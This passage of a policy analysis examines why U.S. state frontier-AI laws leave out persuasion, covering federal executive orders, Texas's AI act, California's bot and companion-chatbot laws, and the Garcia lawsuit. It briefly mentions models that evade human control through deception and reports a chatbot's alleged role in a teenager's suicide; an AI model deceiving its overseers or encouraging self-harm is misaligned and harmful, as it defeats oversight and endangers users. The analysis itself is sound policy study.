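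The plan included some AI safety measures. AGORA's summary lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, national security assessments and safeguards against deepfakes. The Trump administration's worries about weapons and hacking therefore overlapped with those of California's Democrats. The plan also directed NIST to test Chinese models for agreement with the Communist Party's talking points. The administration evidently thought a model's political influence was worth measuring, at least when the model came from a rival country.

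Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in federal agencies the same day. Fenwick's *Trump Administration Releases Sweeping AI Action Plan* quotes the order's rule that developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily see them. The order governs federal purchases, and the government has more freedom when it chooses a product than when it regulates one. The order also told officials to give vendors some latitude.

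Someone in the government still has to decide which judgments are ideological, the same kind of decision conservatives did not want California to make about misinformation. The EFF criticized the order as a threat to civil liberties, so the administration's opponents were now raising the speech objection too.

Conservative policymakers thus accept that AI models can influence what people believe. The Action Plan's section on free speech begins with AI's "profound role in how we educate our children, do our jobs, and consume media." The dispute is about who should judge that influence. A bill to measure persuasion neutrally, without reference to truth or misinformation, might have attracted some conservatives, but neither sponsor proposed one.

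### The December 2025 order on state AI laws

Trump signed the order aimed directly at the states on December 11, 2025. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) complains that state laws create a patchwork of 50 systems, that some of them regulate conduct in other states, and that some require companies to "embed ideological bias within models." The only example is Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which, according to the order, might force a model to give false results to avoid treating protected groups differently. The order does not name SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

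It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. At a minimum, the list had to include laws "that require AI models to alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may make developers disclose or report information in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

The wording about truthful outputs does not fit SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither law dictates the content of a model's outputs. A persuasion category could have changed that. Models persuade largely with facts, so the easiest way to make one less persuasive might be to have it present fewer facts. A federal lawyer could then argue that the state was making the model withhold the truth. The state could reply that it had ordered no particular change, but the accusation would be much more plausible than the same accusation against a rule about nerve agents.

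The wording on disclosures fits both laws better because they mostly require reporting. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* predicted that the federal government might attack the RAISE Act as compelled speech that forces developers to adopt "ideological" safety standards. It would be much easier to call a safety plan ideological if it covered political manipulation than if it covered biological weapons.

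The order's other parts gave federal agencies several ways to put pressure on states:

- The attorney general had to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- States on the Commerce Department's list would lose some federal broadband money, and other agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when federal law against deceptive business practices displaces state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.
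- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national reporting standard for AI that would displace conflicting state laws.

An executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself. Preemption requires a federal statute, or an agency using power that a statute gave it, and it is doubtful that Congress gave the FCC power over AI models. A national reporting standard would also compel companies to speak, so it would have to pass the same First Amendment tests that the order invokes against the states.

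The order also required White House advisers to draft a national law under which "children are protected, censorship is prevented, copyrights are respected, and communities are safeguarded." The draft could not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety. The administration was therefore willing to leave room for state laws on how chatbots treat children, including some on manipulation, while attacking state rules it regarded as ideological.

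### What followed in 2026

The Justice Department created its task force on January 9, 2026, but the rest of the plan went slowly. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the task force was supposed to wait for the Commerce Department's list. S&P Global Market Intelligence reported that the list was due on March 11. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), reported on June 22 that Commerce had still not published it. The FTC's statement was also more than two months late, and the FCC could not start because its deadline ran from the date the list was published.

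No official federal list existed by late June, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act were not on one. The first case the task force joined was xAI's suit against Colorado's discrimination law. xAI sued on April 9, and the Justice Department intervened two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked it three days later. Jung counts this as the task force's first win, but the state had agreed to the pause before the court acted, so the outcome is weak evidence of how a contested case would go. Colorado's legislators then advanced a bill to replace the law with a narrower one.

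One request to include the RAISE Act on the list is public. Representatives Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, both Republicans, wrote to the Commerce Department on February 19 about laws in their own states (Evans 2026). They complained that the RAISE Act would burden innovation, that it effectively made New York a national regulator, and that it might violate the Constitution's limits on state regulation of interstate commerce. They mentioned that the department's review would cover the First Amendment, but made no free speech argument against the Act. They also wrongly said that the Act required annual audits, a provision New York's legislature had removed before passing the bill.

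The letter did not mention SB 53, but this means little because neither of the people who wrote it represents California. Other conservatives did describe state AI laws as censorship. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a campaign group, reacted to the December order by accusing state governments of "plotting to impose their censorship agenda" on American AI.

The White House released its proposal for a national law in March 2026. Hayden (2026) notes in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a report from the Institute for Family Studies, that the administration defended the proposal by warning about "woke" laws in Democratic states, and gave the RAISE Act and Colorado's law as examples. The label doesn't fit the RAISE Act, which has no rule on bias, discrimination or the opinions a model may express. If New York's drafters left persuasion out to avoid being accused of imposing an ideology, the omission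 did not prevent the accusation.

Members of Congress had several ideas of their own about what should happen to state laws. The table is based on Jung and on Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Duties for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Ted Cruz's moratorium (2025) | A freeze on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 | None |
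| White House framework (March 2026) | Preempts laws that impose "undue burdens" | Left to Congress |
| Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft (March 2026) | Preempts laws that conflict with its own rules | Set by the bill |
| Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell's bill (2026) | No open ban, though Jung thinks federal agencies could come to occupy the field | Voluntary best practices |
| Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft (June 2026) | Three-year ban on state rules aimed at the development of AI models | Large developers must address and disclose "catastrophic" risks |

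The draft by Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, came closest to the approach of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Neither Jung nor Law360 mentions persuasion or manipulation in describing it. The draft met resistance at once. A House commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue," and the commission's Democratic co-chair, Valerie Foushee, denounced all efforts to preempt the states. Anthropic, which had backed SB 53, wanted courts to read any preemption narrowly.

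### Whether political pressure explains the omission

The list of risks predates the federal campaign, since SB 1047 already included most of them seven months before Trump's order on censorship.

An even earlier list appears in an order that Joe Biden, a Democrat, signed as president in October 2023. The order made companies report on their most powerful models, using the same threshold of 10^26 operations that the states later adopted. Its definition of a dangerous model gave as examples models that help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The definition left out mass persuasion, and the order dealt with fake media in a separate section. Biden's officials were not trying to please Trump's supporters, so this is good evidence that people worried about AI catastrophes arrived at this list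 for other reasons.

This evidence isn't conclusive, because conservatives were already accusing the government of censorship by then. The trial judge in *Murthy* had issued his injunction in July 2023, and White House lawyers may well have become careful about anything that looked like policing opinion. But they would have feared litigation over federal conduct, which had little to do with a California state senator.

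Republicans also had little direct power over either bill. Democrats controlled both legislatures and both governors' offices, so conservatives could influence the bills only through the courts, the federal government, or the sponsors' wish for Republican votes.

Federal officials were threatening state AI laws while California's Assembly was considering SB 53, but leaving out persuasion would not have protected the bill. Cruz's moratorium was aimed at state AI laws generally, whatever risks they covered. The Senate removed it on July 1, 2025, and Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise collapsed. Three weeks later, the Action Plan proposed steering federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" rules, so the test was again how heavily a state regulated AI. A sponsor worried about these threats would have cut the bill's duties or raised its thresholds. Legislators did make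 SB 53 lighter, but in response to industry groups' complaints.

The December order came more than ten weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, so it cannot have influenced that law. It came eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, but New York's legislature had settled its own list in June and sent her the bill on December 9, two days before Trump acted. The order could have strengthened the case for adopting California's text, which already left out persuasion, because having the same rule in two states would reduce the patchwork of state laws. Between December and March, when New York finished its amendment, the order gave legislators a reason not to add anything about speech, but no source reports that anyone wanted to add anything.

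The remaining possible motive is a wish for bipartisan support. The RAISE Act passed with many Republican votes, and it could have lost some of them by including a persuasion category. That may have mattered to Bores and Gounardes, but the sponsors' public statements about scope do not mention conservatives or accusations of censorship. The letters that business groups sent to California's legislature do not mention them either, even though those groups would have had no reason to hide such an argument from Democrats who might share it.

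A private conversation might have left no trace, so the lack of a statement does not settle the matter. But the two states' other actions suggest that their officials were not especially afraid of being accused of censorship. Both attorneys general publicly sided with the federal government in *Murthy*. Newsom signed two deepfake laws that Elon Musk's company and conservative satirists were certain to call censorship. New York required social media companies to report on disinformation.

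Republicans did not oppose every law on manipulation. Texas, which they control, restricted some kinds of AI manipulation in June 2025. A drafter who wanted conservative support could have borrowed wording from the Texas law.

The federal campaign better explains why California and New York have not added persuasion to their laws since. After December 2025, a state that did so would risk being put on the Commerce Department's list, being sued by a task force created solely to challenge state AI laws, and losing broadband money. If Congress passed Obernolte and Trahan's draft, states probably couldn't add persuasion for three years, because the draft forbids rules aimed at model development and a new duty on frontier developers is such a rule. But states could still regulate how companies offer and use AI products, which is how most of them have approached manipulation so far.

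## State laws that do regulate manipulation by AI

Neither the First Amendment nor the fight over "censorship" has stopped states from passing some laws that regulate manipulation by AI. Texas law has a section headed "Manipulation of human behavior". California restricted deceptive bots in 2018 and passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025. None of these laws covers persuasion in general, and their earlier drafts help explain why.

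### Texas: from manipulative techniques to incitement

In October 2024, Texas state representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, released the first draft of the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*. It would have banned AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban would have applied if a technique had "the objective or the effect" of impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, led someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and was likely to cause significant harm. This wording comes almost directly from the European Union's AI Act.

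The ban could have covered some political persuasion, since a vote is a decision and a campaign could use a chatbot to lie to voters. The state would still have had to show significant harm to a person or group, which is difficult when the harm is a changed vote. But unlike SB 53, the draft did not limit harm to injuries and lost property.

The draft also included a reporting duty for developers of "high-risk" systems, which help make important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and insurance. Developers would have had to tell the businesses using their systems about any foreseeable risk of "deceptive manipulation or coercion of human behavior". If they became aware of such a risk, they would have had to investigate it and inform the attorney general. The draft exempted systems that only answer questions under a suitable use policy, unless they contributed to one of those decisions,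 so the duty would not have applied to most general chatbots. A Republican had proposed these mandatory reports on manipulation almost a year before California passed SB 53, which does not require them.

Capriglione filed a revised bill on December 23, 2024. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1709* kept the ban on manipulative techniques word for word. It also would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to adopt a policy for identifying and reducing the risk of prohibited uses, including manipulation.

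The Texas bill met strong opposition from the right. Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas* reports that free-market and libertarian groups called it a "blue-state model that hampers innovation", and that the Trump administration's lighter approach to AI strengthened their criticism. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Texas Plows Ahead* described the bill as the most aggressive AI regulation with a serious chance of becoming law in America. The article mentioned the ban on subliminal manipulation, but it objected to broad liability for discrimination, constant paperwork and a powerful new regulator. Bloomberg Government's *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025) objected to the cost for businesses and to the European model.

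On March 14, 2025, Capriglione replaced the bill with HB 149, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. As filed, it had two sections on manipulation. One barred people from intentionally developing or deploying AI to incite or encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime. The other kept the earlier bill's heading about circumventing "informed decision-making" but prohibited only the intentional use of deceptive trade practices, which Texas consumer law already defined.

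| Version | What it bans as manipulation | What it says about speech and rights |
|---|---|---|
| First draft (October 2024) and HB 1709 (December 2024) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort decisions and cause significant harm | Nobody may read the law as adversely affecting free speech |
| HB 149 as filed (March 2025) | Intentional incitement of self-harm, harm to others or crime, and intentional deceptive trade practices | The same clause, plus a ban on political viewpoint discrimination by AI |
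| HB 149 as enacted (June 2025) | AI that someone intentionally aims at inciting or encouraging self-harm, harm to others or crime | The same clause, plus a ban on AI built or used solely to impair constitutional rights |

The first draft contained both the clause protecting free speech and the broadest ban, so legislators did not add the clause in exchange for narrowing the bill. Such a clause is also weak protection, because it can help a judge choose between two readings of an ambiguous section but can't undo a ban on manipulative techniques.

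### Why Texas narrowed its ban

The explanations Texans gave at the time concerned regulatory burden. The director of the legislature's technology caucus told Pluribus News that the new bill better reflected the views of "various groups" that had commented on the old one. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian research group, praised Capriglione for steering away from "a European-style regulatory approach". Neither mentioned a free speech problem with the manipulation ban. In their official statement of intent, included in the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the sponsors expressed concern about privacy, bias and mistaken decisions but did not discuss manipulation.

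People did object to HB 149 on free speech grounds, but they were objecting to its ban on political viewpoint discrimination, which would have stopped online services from using AI to remove or restrict users' posts because of their political speech. MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* connects this ban to conservative complaints about censorship on social media. NetChoice, the technology trade group, told a House committee that Texas was trying to relitigate the content moderation dispute that the group had taken to the Supreme Court in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Scott Babwah Brennen, a technology policy researcher at New York University, made a similar criticism, and even Thierer thought the ban raised "red flags".

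According to TCJL's *AI Regulatory Legislation Clears House Committee*, the committee unanimously approved a version that kept both the viewpoint ban and the ban on deceptive trade practices. A floor amendment published by the Texas Legislature then replaced the viewpoint ban with the sentence about impairing constitutional rights. The version the House passed also omitted the ban on deceptive trade practices. Legislators may have dropped it because Texas already prohibited those practices.

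So the best-documented speech objection in Texas led to the removal of a rule against censorship rather than one against manipulation. Free speech concerns could still have influenced the manipulation section. Capriglione required intent and limited the ban to conduct that states may more readily punish, which is roughly what lawyers would have done to make the section easier to defend. But they would have done the same to satisfy businesses that feared liability for accidental effects.

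The Texas House approved the bill 146 to 3, according to TCAI's *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025). Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, signed it on June 22, 2025, while Congress was considering a freeze on state AI laws. In a statement attached to the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), Abbott told state agencies to protect Texas's federal funding if Congress barred states from enforcing such rules. Conservative politics evidently did not keep the word "manipulation" out of an AI law, at least in 2025.

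### What the Texas law covers

The law that Texas enacted prohibits developing or deploying AI in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, harm to others or crime. Only the attorney general can sue under the law, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. A violation that the company cannot fix carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000. A company is not liable merely because someone else used its system in a prohibited way, which addresses NetChoice's complaint that developers might have to pay for what users prompted.

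Capriglione told IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, that the law was meant to deal with harm from the misuse of AI (*Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*). Because the law requires intent, it is a very limited remedy for manipulation. If a company designed a chatbot to keep people talking, and it encouraged a depressed user to commit suicide, the attorney general would have to show that someone intended the system to do that. A company that was careless, or that cared only about engagement, would probably escape liability.

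The section is broader, though, than the incitement rule in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, because it covers encouragement as well as incitement and does not require that the crime be imminent. Suppose an activist group built a chatbot to persuade people to join an illegal sit-in. Trespassing is a crime, so the section seems to cover the chatbot, but *Brandenburg* would usually protect a person who made the same argument. A judge would have to read the section narrowly, perhaps with the help of the free speech clause, or declare it unconstitutional in such a case. Texas therefore came closer, probably unintentionally, to restricting political persuasion than the section's references to self-harm and crime suggest.

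The Texas House was also willing to regulate political media directly. Texas Scorecard's *2025 the Year Texas Lawmakers Tried to Criminalize Political Memes* describes HB 366, which would have made it a crime to distribute altered political media without a state-mandated disclaimer. The House passed it 102 to 40, despite complaints that it threatened satire and ordinary people's speech, but it did not become law. The vote was much closer than the one on HB 149, as one would expect if political speech makes legislators more cautious. Still, a Republican House approved a bill much like California's deepfake laws.

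### California's 2018 bot law

California's bot law is direct evidence that speech objections can change a law about persuasion. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) bars people from using a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and thereby encourage a purchase or influence a vote in an election. It defines a bot as an online account that operates almost entirely without a person. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot does not violate the law.

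Senator Bob Hertzberg's original bill was much broader. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018) describes a version from March 2018 that covered any undisclosed bot used with the intention of misleading people, whatever its purpose. It also required online platforms to let users report undisclosed bots, respond quickly, and regularly update the attorney general on the complaints and what they had done about them.

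On April 12, the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the bill in a letter to another Senate committee. CapRadio's *Bot Bill Moves Ahead in California Legislature but Not Without Opposition* (2018) quotes the letter's warning that the bill would discourage ordinary uses of bots "ranging from poetry to political speech". EFF (2018) argued that a bot's messages are often a person's own speech, put through a computer program. Some lawyers now make roughly the same argument about the output of AI models.

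In a second letter on May 21, EFF urged Hertzberg to withdraw the bill until he fixed its "fundamental constitutional deficiencies". EFF sympathized with his concern about Russian bots in the 2016 election and bots used for fraud, but thought requiring every bot to carry a label was the wrong solution. The bill's supporters also cited the 2016 election, along with bots that spread disinformation after school shootings. By June, Hertzberg was telling reporters he had narrowed the bill.

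Legislators amended the bill five times, limiting it to sales and votes and removing the platforms' duties. After Governor Jerry Brown signed it, EFF called the changes "a crucial victory" and wrote that it had worked with Hertzberg's office to remove the dangerous parts. EFF had feared that one provision would become a censorship tool, threaten anonymity and lead platforms to take down lawful speech by real people. EFF was probably referring to the duty to handle reports, since a user could report a human opponent as a bot and a cautious platform might then remove the account.

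The sponsor rewrote the bill in response to an advocacy group's constitutional objections, without a court order. The same thing could have happened to a persuasion category in SB 53, but the 2018 dispute left letters, news reports and successive drafts, and no similar records have come to light for SB 53. Their absence makes it less likely that speech objections removed a persuasion category from that bill, though Wiener could have rejected the idea before writing anything down.

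EFF's free speech objections narrowed SB 1001, but the law still covers political persuasion intended to influence an election. Hertzberg kept the election provision by making the rule depend on deception and intent, and by letting people avoid liability with a disclosure.

SB 1001's limits leave large gaps, as two experiments show. The researchers who secretly used chatbots to change minds on Reddit hid the fact that their accounts were bots, but the law probably would not have covered them because they weren't selling anything or trying to influence a vote in an election. It also would not have covered the chatbot that Velez and colleagues built, because users knew they were talking to a chatbot, even though they didn't know it was trying to persuade them. The law deals with bots that pretend to be people, but the most capable persuasive systems can now persuade people without doing so.

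The law sets no penalty of its own, so officials must enforce it through other statutes, such as California's general law against unfair business practices. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), which would revise the law, still described its prohibition as existing law in the spring of 2025, which suggests that no court had struck it down. The absence of such a ruling is weak evidence that the law is constitutional, because a bot's owner can comply by adding a short notice, and few people who deceive voters with hidden bots would want to identify themselves by suing.

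### Companion chatbots and children

California's SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, covers companion chatbots, which give humanlike responses and can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53.

Operators must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. They must have a published procedure for dealing with talk of suicide and self-harm, including referral to a crisis service. If an operator knows a user is a child, it must take reasonable measures to prevent some sexual content and, at least every three hours, remind the child to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

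An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique that slot machines use to keep people playing. Legislators removed that provision before they passed the bill but kept the rules about suicide and self-harm, much the same choice that Texas made. People can agree that a death is harmful more easily than they can decide when an appealing conversation has become manipulative.

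Legislators knew that SB 243 might be challenged in court. In July 2025, the Assembly Judiciary Committee approved it 7–0, even though Padilla, the bill's author, raised possible constitutional and preemption problems. The Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025) reports that several legislators acknowledged that day that their technology bills might face difficult challenges in federal court. California's legislators were therefore openly discussing the First Amendment in connection with AI in the same month that SB 53 reached its July version.

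On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots away from children if the chatbots could foreseeably do things such as encourage self-harm or put agreement with a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy. He objected that the restrictions were so broad that they might lead to a complete ban on children's use of these products, cutting off their access to useful technology.

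The following year he signed much stronger rules. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes two laws of September 10, 2026, that amend SB 243. The more important one, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", requires operators to conduct and document a "comprehensive risk assessment" concerning child users and submit to independent child safety audits. According to Tobey and colleagues, no other state requires either. The law also adds age verification and default limits on how long a child can chat. Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids* describes the chatbot rules as part of a package of more than a dozen bills on children's online safety.

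The risk assessment is the part most relevant to SB 53. A company must look for dangers in conversations between its product and a child, write them down and reduce them. The Ninth Circuit blocked a similar duty in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, which concerned California's Design Code. California has a better argument this time, because the operator assesses what its own chatbot does rather than what other people post, and the clearest danger is suicide. But a judge could still conclude that the duty forces companies to give opinions on which conversations are harmful. By 2026, the legislature was willing to take that legal risk to protect children.

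Children have First Amendment rights too. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state had not proved that the games caused violence. But in 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check users' ages, applying a more lenient test than strict scrutiny. States therefore have somewhat more freedom to regulate what chatbots say to children, particularly sexual material, but judges may still ask for evidence of harm.

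### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October, arguing that they had released a dangerously designed product and failed to warn families about it. She later campaigned for California's SB 243.

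Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. It relied on its users' right to receive speech and on older cases in which courts rejected lawsuits blaming suicides on music or games. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims continue. She accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had not explained to her satisfaction why words a language model strings together should count as speech.

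Conway also treated Character.AI as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Garcia could sue over the service's failure to check users' ages, for example. This distinction would help a state defend rules on age checks and time limits, because a judge could uphold them without deciding whether a chatbot's individual sentences are protected. It would help less in defending a rule about political persuasion, which works through the ideas themselves.

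In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Conway had left open whether AI output is speech, so it is wrong to cite the case as holding that it is not. Her order came too late to affect the first drafts of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but legislators could see from it, before they finished either law, that at least one federal judge would not automatically give a chatbot the same protection as a newspaper.

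A more recent California ruling supports rules about design. SB 976, a 2024 law, bars social media companies from giving children feeds based on their past behavior unless a parent agrees. Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block enforcement against Meta, TikTok and YouTube in his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The companies argued that their feeds convey a message about what users will find interesting. Davila answered that an algorithm predicting what will keep someone engaged is "merely a mirror" of the user's apparent interests and does not express an opinion.

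A state could try the same argument about chatbots, since many also adapt to what users seem to like. But a feed arranges videos other people made, while a chatbot produces new sentences with their own meaning, which weakens the comparison. Davila's reasoning might support a limit on features that reward long use, but it would hardly support a limit on arguments for a candidate. The same court had also blocked SB 976's disclosure requirement in 2024, which also suggests that a state cannot assume a duty to report is safer than a restriction.

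### Testing the pattern

These laws suggest that states regulate manipulation when the victim is a child, when the harm is physical or commercial, or when somebody intended it. States seldom regulate influence over adults' political beliefs. Free speech law could explain this pattern, because it gives states more freedom to punish fraud and protect children than to restrict political argument.

States do sometimes regulate manipulation by AI. SB 1001 covers votes, and AB 2839 covered fake media that might damage a candidate until a federal judge struck it down. New York requires labels on deceptive election media, and the Texas House voted for criminal penalties. In 2026 a California Senate committee also approved SB 1159, a bill against using AI to flood government bodies with public comments, some in the names of real residents. The office of Senator Christopher Cabaldon, the bill's author,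 reports that the vote was unanimous and bipartisan.

Each of these exceptions typically targets deception about who is speaking or whether a recording is real, such as when a bot passes for a person, a fake video passes for a real one, or one lobbying firm passes for thousands of residents. A chatbot that says it is an AI and gives a voter twenty reasons to support a tax cut doesn't deceive anyone in that way, even if some of the reasons are false. The pattern is therefore better described as a distinction between disguise and argument than between politics and everything else. Most of the persuasive power that Hackenburg and colleagues measured comes from argument.

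The First Amendment is one good explanation for that distinction. Another is that a disguise is easier to define and prove than an unfair argument. Harm to individuals is also easier to identify: when a child dies, legislators can hear from the grieving family and blame a company, but nobody can identify the voters whose minds a chatbot changed. Finally, businesses fight vague rules about "manipulation" because such rules are expensive to follow. The history of the Texas bill best supports the explanation about business opposition, while the history of SB 1001 best supports the one about the First Amendment.

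A stronger test would be a frontier AI bill in another state that counted manipulation among its catastrophic risks. Utah's HB 286, a 2026 bill by Republican Doug Fiefia, partly fit that description. It proposed that large frontier developers publish plans for protecting children as well as plans for catastrophic risks. The White House told Utah's legislators that it opposed the bill, even though Trump had promised in a December 2025 order to leave room for state rules on child safety.

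Fiefia's proposal fits the pattern because it addressed harm to children, not the persuasion of adults. It also shows that a frontier AI bill can include a danger with its own measure of harm, without claiming that the danger could kill more than 50 people in one incident. California and New York could have treated persuasion the same way, with a separate duty and definition, and left their lists of catastrophic risks unchanged.
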